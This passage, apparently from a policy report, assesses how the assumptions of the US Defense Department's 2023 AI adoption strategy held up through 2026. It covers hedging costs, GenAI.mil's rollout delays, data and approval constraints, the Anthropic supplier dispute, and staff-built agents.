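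Cheap hedges can also make expensive ones affordable by splitting them into stages. At a probability of 10%, building the reserve computing centre immediately loses 300 on average (300 − 600). But the department might spend 30 on a site and a power connection, and build the centre only if the quarterly tests give a warning. Suppose a warning comes in 20% of futures, general capability follows in half of those, and it never comes without one. The overall probability is still 10%. Suppose also that the department can build in time after a warning only if it already has the site. The site is then worth

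0.2 × (0.5 × 3,000 − 600) = 180

which is six times its cost. For the planner at 2%, a warning comes in only 4% of futures and the site is worth 36, still slightly more than 30. So the sceptic and the believer can agree on the next step even for computing, provided that somebody is running the tests.

The rule is easy to abuse because anyone can justify a hedge by imagining a bigger disaster, so S has to be a loss that the hedge would actually prevent. For the quarterly tests, S might be the money the department would otherwise spend on custom systems that a general model was about to make obsolete. If two hedges would prevent the same loss, the second is worth much less than the table suggests.

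False alarms add to the cost. If the tests have a 10% chance of causing a needless change of plan that costs $20 million, their expected cost rises from $5 million to $7 million (5 + 0.1 × 20), which is still less than the most sceptical planner's figure of $10 million. That expense would be trivial for the Pentagon as a whole but could be a real sacrifice for the CDAO, the one office able to run the tests. The CDAO had $36.8 million in 2023 for fielding AI in the combatant commands, and the invented $5 million is about 14% of that. Staffing the tests may have been harder than funding them, because they would have needed some of the specialists who were already scarce.

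Even so, given what people knew in June 2023, leaving out the cheapest measures is hard to defend. Matheny had recommended in April that the department's cybersecurity teams watch for specific advances in AI. The British ministry had promised horizon scanning the year before, and three of the labs' main statements were already public. The drafters had much better reasons for not committing large sums to general capability or naming a date for it.

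A hedge also has to last through changes of government. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and another in 2026 set up voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models". A modest testing programme inside the CDAO might have lasted longer than a reporting rule imposed by presidential order, because fewer people would have had a reason to cancel it.

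### What critics said at the time

The best-documented criticism of the strategy, from the department's Inspector General in 2024, was about management. The inspectors wanted an approved implementation plan and definitions of key terms, and the CDAO objected to both.

A strategy that doesn't define AI can cover any new system without an amendment, which suited Martell's wish to keep options open. But officials who haven't written down what they mean by AI will also find it harder to notice when the technology they are buying has changed. The inspectors who complained about definitions had a simpler concern. They wanted everyone carrying out the plan to understand it in the same way.

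GAO's auditors were more satisfied and judged that the strategy and its guidance met both of their 2022 requests. Neither request required the department to state what it expected AI to be able to do, so a strategy could meet both without examining its assumptions about AI capability.

Officials mostly defended the strategy on organisational grounds. Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon policy official, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies after the launch. He cited the creation of the CDAO and said the department's recent strategy updates brought AI adoption into line with its wider defence strategy, according to an article on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

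None of these exchanges was about general capability. Task Force Lima came closer in December 2024, although its subject was generative AI rather than the strategy. Its advice covered monitoring new advances and licensing frontier models, two of the cheaper hedges.

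## How have the strategy's assumptions held up in practice?

Experience since 2023 has tested four of the strategy's assumptions: that the department could deploy AI quickly, that data was the main constraint, that the department could choose freely among competing suppliers, and that AI would inform decisions and people would make them. A bad result can come from poor execution of a sound plan as well as from a wrong assumption. If perfect execution would not have prevented the failure, the assumption was probably wrong.

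### The wait for a general model

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that the department opened GenAI.mil to almost its entire workforce on 9 December 2025. The fielding lag, from public release to general availability, was 1,001 days, or about 33 months.

This figure measures how long staff waited for a model at least as good as GPT-4, not how old the model was when they got it. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini, which was newer than GPT-4, so most staff went from having no approved model at work to having a fairly recent one. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.3 months, as METR estimated for this period, it grew roughly 200-fold during the wait.

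Some staff had a chatbot much earlier. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. It had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before it closed in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Others used CamoGPT or AskSage. DefenseScoop described the services' efforts as fragmented and complicated by problems with data ownership and purchasing.

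NIPRGPT began much as the agile method prescribes, with real users trying an early version. The strategy promised successful products a clear route to wide adoption, but the department closed NIPRGPT and bought a commercial replacement, GenAI.mil. The purchase was consistent with the strategy's preference for buying over building. One defence official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, but a senior Army official called its Gemini model one of the best the department had supplied, if not the best.

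The growth in adoption also looks smaller when the pilots are counted. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. That is an increase of 1,775%, but measured from NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, the increase is 114%.

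The two starting figures probably count different things. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the 80,000 as users of commercial tools, while NIPRGPT's total may include people who tried it once. The later figure may also include one-time users. Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but the department's February announcement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, counted unique users, which includes anyone who logged in once.

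### The lag in 2026

In the Department of War strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to staff within 30 days of their public release. The 2023 strategy had set no target for this total lag. Hegseth made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models and wrote that the department couldn't work with models that were "months or years old".

The department missed the target for many of that year's models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the site. By June the launch was expected in "early July", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. xAI's Grok went live the same day, 265 days after GenAI.mil opened with a menu that listed Grok as coming soon.

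The cause was mostly security approval. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported "months of security testing". A former defence official said this testing involved the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, according to Military Times (2026).

Staff couldn't use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil until August 31, 2026, so any model OpenAI released that year before August missed the 30-day target there. A model from early January would have taken about eight months to reach staff, and one from the end of July about one month. Some units may have had earlier access through pilot projects. New versions of Gemini were probably easier to add, since Google's product had been on the site from the start.

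A lag of 203 days is far better than one of 1,001, but AI progress was faster by 2026. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, users 203 days behind have models with about 28% of that time horizon. A 30-day lag would give them about 82%.

Staff could make new tools quickly once they had an approved platform. In the spring of 2026, they built 100,000 "agents", programs set up for particular tasks, in about two weeks. The strategy's promise of deployment in "hours or days" was therefore realistic for small tools on a system that had already passed its security checks, but it was a poor guide to how soon a new kind of AI would arrive.

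Michael blamed the long wait on the department's confusion. Before December, he said, "the rules were unclear" and staff didn't know where to find AI or what they could use it for, "so we just blew through that". This suggests that better execution would have shortened the wait considerably, since the 2023 strategy had already promised to remove policy barriers and speed up security approvals. But Michael had an interest in making his predecessors look slow, and ChatGPT still took 203 days under his own leadership, despite a "wartime" order to remove obstacles. The strategy's assumption was at fault more narrowly, because its drafters expected fast release cycles to keep the department up to date and so made nobody responsible for the time before the first release.

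### Was data the main constraint?

GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, and the department didn't have to fix its records first. Troops told DefenseScoop they used it for award nominations, emails, memoranda, performance reviews and written orders. An infantry corporal outlined his company's standard procedures, had the model fill them in, and found that the result included points he hadn't considered. None of these tasks needed much departmental data, so Martell's warning that AI without high-quality data was "a fool's errand" was wrong about a large and popular group of uses.

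The warning held up better on questions of fact. A defence official told DefenseScoop that, by default, Gemini on GenAI.mil seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages, which he called "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Earlier military chatbots had searched documents that users selected. Staff could turn off the web material, but the department hadn't trained them to use the tool, so most wouldn't have known to look for the setting.

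Auditors have looked more broadly at what slows the government's use of AI. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors interviewed officials at the Pentagon and four other agencies and examined 13 AI purchases in detail. All five agencies reported the same six kinds of difficulty:

- finding experts, such as data scientists and software engineers;
- protecting the government's data and securing rights to intellectual property;
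- slow purchasing procedures;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
- testing AI early and continuing to evaluate it;
- pricing and overall cost.

The list doesn't include poor data quality, and the nearest item concerns who may use the data. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, couldn't share an AI system's damage assessments with other agencies because they hadn't secured the rights when they signed the contract. The team behind Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training.

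GAO's evidence is limited because the 13 purchases aren't a representative sample, and because auditors who ask about buying AI will mostly hear about problems with buying. Some officials with more established projects also told the auditors that data was paramount and that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms, a view Martell would have shared.

Access to data was still a problem in 2026. Hegseth gave components 30 days to send the CDAO their data catalogues, which list what data they hold and how to get it. A May 2021 memorandum had already required them to keep such catalogues. He also gave anyone who refused a CDAO request for data seven days to justify the refusal. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, calls the department's data sets "vast but fragmented". In terms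 of the strategy's two checklists, these accounts describe problems with finding and obtaining data more than with its accuracy.

The other constraints affect different kinds of work.

| Constraint | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fragmented data sets, and a new order to hand over catalogues | Answers that depend on the department's own facts |
| Computing | A request for nearly $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 | Classified and more demanding uses |
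| Approvals and contracts | 203 days to add ChatGPT | The arrival of new models |
| Staff | A loss of about 10% of civilian employees in 2025 | Testing, buying and training |

Computing capacity has become a larger concern as use of AI has grown. Michael said the department needed more capacity before it could expand its uses of AI, and that it couldn't rent all of it from commercial cloud companies. Secret work has to run on separate systems with no connection to outside networks. He also worried about electricity supply and local opposition to data centres. The shortage doesn't contradict the assumptions of the 2023 strategy, which correctly predicted that demand for computing would grow exponentially, but the department was slow to act on that forecast.

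Purchasing can take even longer than security approval. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are "no longer purchasing innovation". Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, said the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI.

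The shortage of staff is partly the department's own doing. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the department shed about a tenth of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. The CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical employees. In *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025), Michael described having to "rebuild talent" there and setting aside time every Tuesday for recruiting. The cuts came under a new administration and were not caused by the 2023 strategy's assumptions or the management of the officials who wrote it, but they worsened a shortage of expertise that the strategy had already named as a limiting factor.

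General models have eased some staff shortages. Employees with no programming background could write agents, and a short-handed team could draft a report. But the department still needed specialists to test models, judge suppliers' claims and negotiate contracts. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training on GenAI.mil, and there was a waiting list.

Up to December 2025, approvals seem to have been the main obstacle for general models. Data was the main constraint only for work that relied on the department's own facts. Better execution could have made data easier to find, but drafting memoranda still wouldn't have required clean data. The strategy was wrong to apply one hierarchy of needs to every kind of AI.

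### Suppliers with terms of their own

The strategy assumed that companies would offer competing models, which the department would test, accredit and customise without becoming dependent on any one supplier. Companies did offer competing models. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In May 2026 it announced partnerships with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

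The 2025 deals were "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules. GAO says these agreements give agencies more flexibility and can attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but risk reducing accountability and transparency. Using them was a practical way to respond to the strategy's demand that contracting be as agile as the industry.

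Contracts with four companies didn't immediately give staff a choice of frontier models. Gemini was the only one on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. When the site opened, a defence official told DefenseScoop that it looked like a set of separate commercial products "that you lock yourself into". In August 2026, a department official said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

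Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the site, but the company and the department disagreed over what the military could do with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

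On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering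 a further appeal.

The dispute exposed a gap in how the 2023 strategy treated dependence on suppliers. The strategy focused on lock-in, where a customer can't leave a supplier because moving its data and software would cost too much. It told officials to keep the rights to government data and to use open standards. These precautions help a customer who wants to leave, but they don't help when a supplier won't agree to certain uses. The strategy doesn't address such restrictions.

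The strategy also assumed competition "based on model performance". The department cited security risk as its reason for excluding Claude, but the underlying disagreement was about permitted uses. The best model for a job could therefore be unavailable because its developer refused the department's terms or because the department refused to deal with the developer. The requirement for "any lawful use" gives the military more freedom with each model it buys but may leave it fewer models to choose from.

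Having several suppliers limited the damage. The department could keep using Gemini and add ChatGPT and Grok, which supports the strategy's advice against relying on one company. But removing a model already built into other systems was evidently slow. The department allowed up to 180 days for it, although it wanted new models within 30 days.

Following the strategy perfectly would probably not have prevented this dispute. Officials could have carried out every instruction on data rights and open standards and still faced a supplier with its own limits on use. The strategy wrongly assumed that once a commercial model had passed the department's tests, the department alone would decide how to use it.

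### A hundred thousand agents

The strategy assumed that AI would supply information and people would decide. AI agents are the most obvious challenge to this assumption because they can carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one.

Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering office, said in spring 2026 that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that the site had more than 1.2 million users by then, or about one agent for every 12 users. The uses officials described were mostly office work. Glassman said a short-staffed team had used the site to write a report for Congress and called it their best in five years. Michael said such a report could take five hours of staff time instead of 200, and gave writing a job description as a simpler example.

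The number of agents is a poor measure of their importance because it doesn't show how many people use them regularly, how many duplicate each other, how often they make mistakes or whether they can act without a person's approval. An agent that formats meeting notes counts the same as one that checks a warehouse's stock. Glassman said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains and compared the problem to measuring what offices had gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

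A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible savings from one use. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. If AI saved 195 hours on every one of them each year, the total would be

1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours

or the work of about 131 full-time employees. That is useful, but tiny for an organisation of 3.5 million people. It is also a generous estimate, since Michael's figures describe one example and some reports must take far less than 200 hours.

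People still sign these reports, so formally they still decide. But an employee who spends five hours on a report instead of 200 can't weigh every choice about which facts to include. The model makes many of those choices in its draft, and the employee may notice only the ones that look wrong. In office work, the line between informing a decision and making it has become less clear than the strategy suggested.

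Michael described a firmer limit on AI's role in targeting. He said in June 2026 that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could then suggest when to strike based on the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. The timing of a strike can affect who is nearby, but in his account AI only advises on it.

The department also planned to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", under Agent Network, a project in Hegseth's January memorandum. "Decision support" implies that people stay in charge of these agents, but "execution" could mean that they do more than advise. According to Military Times, GenAI.mil handles unclassified tasks, and officials at the department and OpenAI didn't intend its models for combat. The 100,000 agents are therefore poor evidence of how much authority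 AI has in war.

At first, staff had little guidance on what to use the models for. When GenAI.mil opened, some asked DefenseScoop whether they should use it to assess the risks of a day at a rifle range or analyse the weather for drone flights, and who would be to blame if an error hurt someone. By June, Michael said the policies were "written out clearly". The 2023 strategy hadn't answered such questions, and had no reason to if AI remained a set of separate, single-purpose tools.

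The strategy assumed that people would make the decisions, and judging by officials' public statements, that has mostly held. This is weak evidence that AI couldn't do more, because it is partly the result of the department's choice to keep people in charge of targets.

### Guidance without results

The clearest failures of execution were in the strategy's follow-up. The implementation guidance came late. According to the DoD Inspector General, the working group that followed it was supposed to write a work plan with measures of progress, then report to the CDAO Council at the end of fiscal year 2024 and every year after.

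GAO was satisfied because the guidance described a process for performance measures and annual reviews. This shows that the CDAO had procedures but doesn't show whether they worked. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General records a completed annual review or any results from the measures. Officials may have completed a review, but there is little public evidence of one.

The CDAO did better on terminology. GAO reports that the office issued a lexicon on 1 September 2023, two months before the strategy's release. The lexicon took its data terms from the intelligence community, and officials said they would base their AI terms on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But in August 2025 the department still had not published a directive assigning responsibilities for AI among its components.

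By September 2025, the CDAO had also ended support for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI that it had inherited from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It told GAO that users had moved to alternatives. The strategy had aimed to centralise platforms for developing AI, but GenAI.mil later centralised access to finished models instead, which requires much less expertise from users.

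Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 replaced the strategy in practice, 26 months after its release. It was one of three he issued that day to set a new agenda for AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum doesn't mention the 2023 strategy, though he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directions. Two annual reviews should have taken place by then, but there is no sign that either prompted the change, which followed a new administration's priorities.

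Hegseth kept the strategy's emphasis on access to data, trials with real users and quick feedback, and added stronger enforcement. Project leaders had to report every month instead of waiting for a yearly review. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by law. He also accepted more risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

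He told the CDAO to measure how much staff used AI systems and how the systems affected missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Usage is much easier to count than effect, but it is a poor guide to value when the secretary has ordered everyone to log in, and heavy use does not show that anyone has checked the output.
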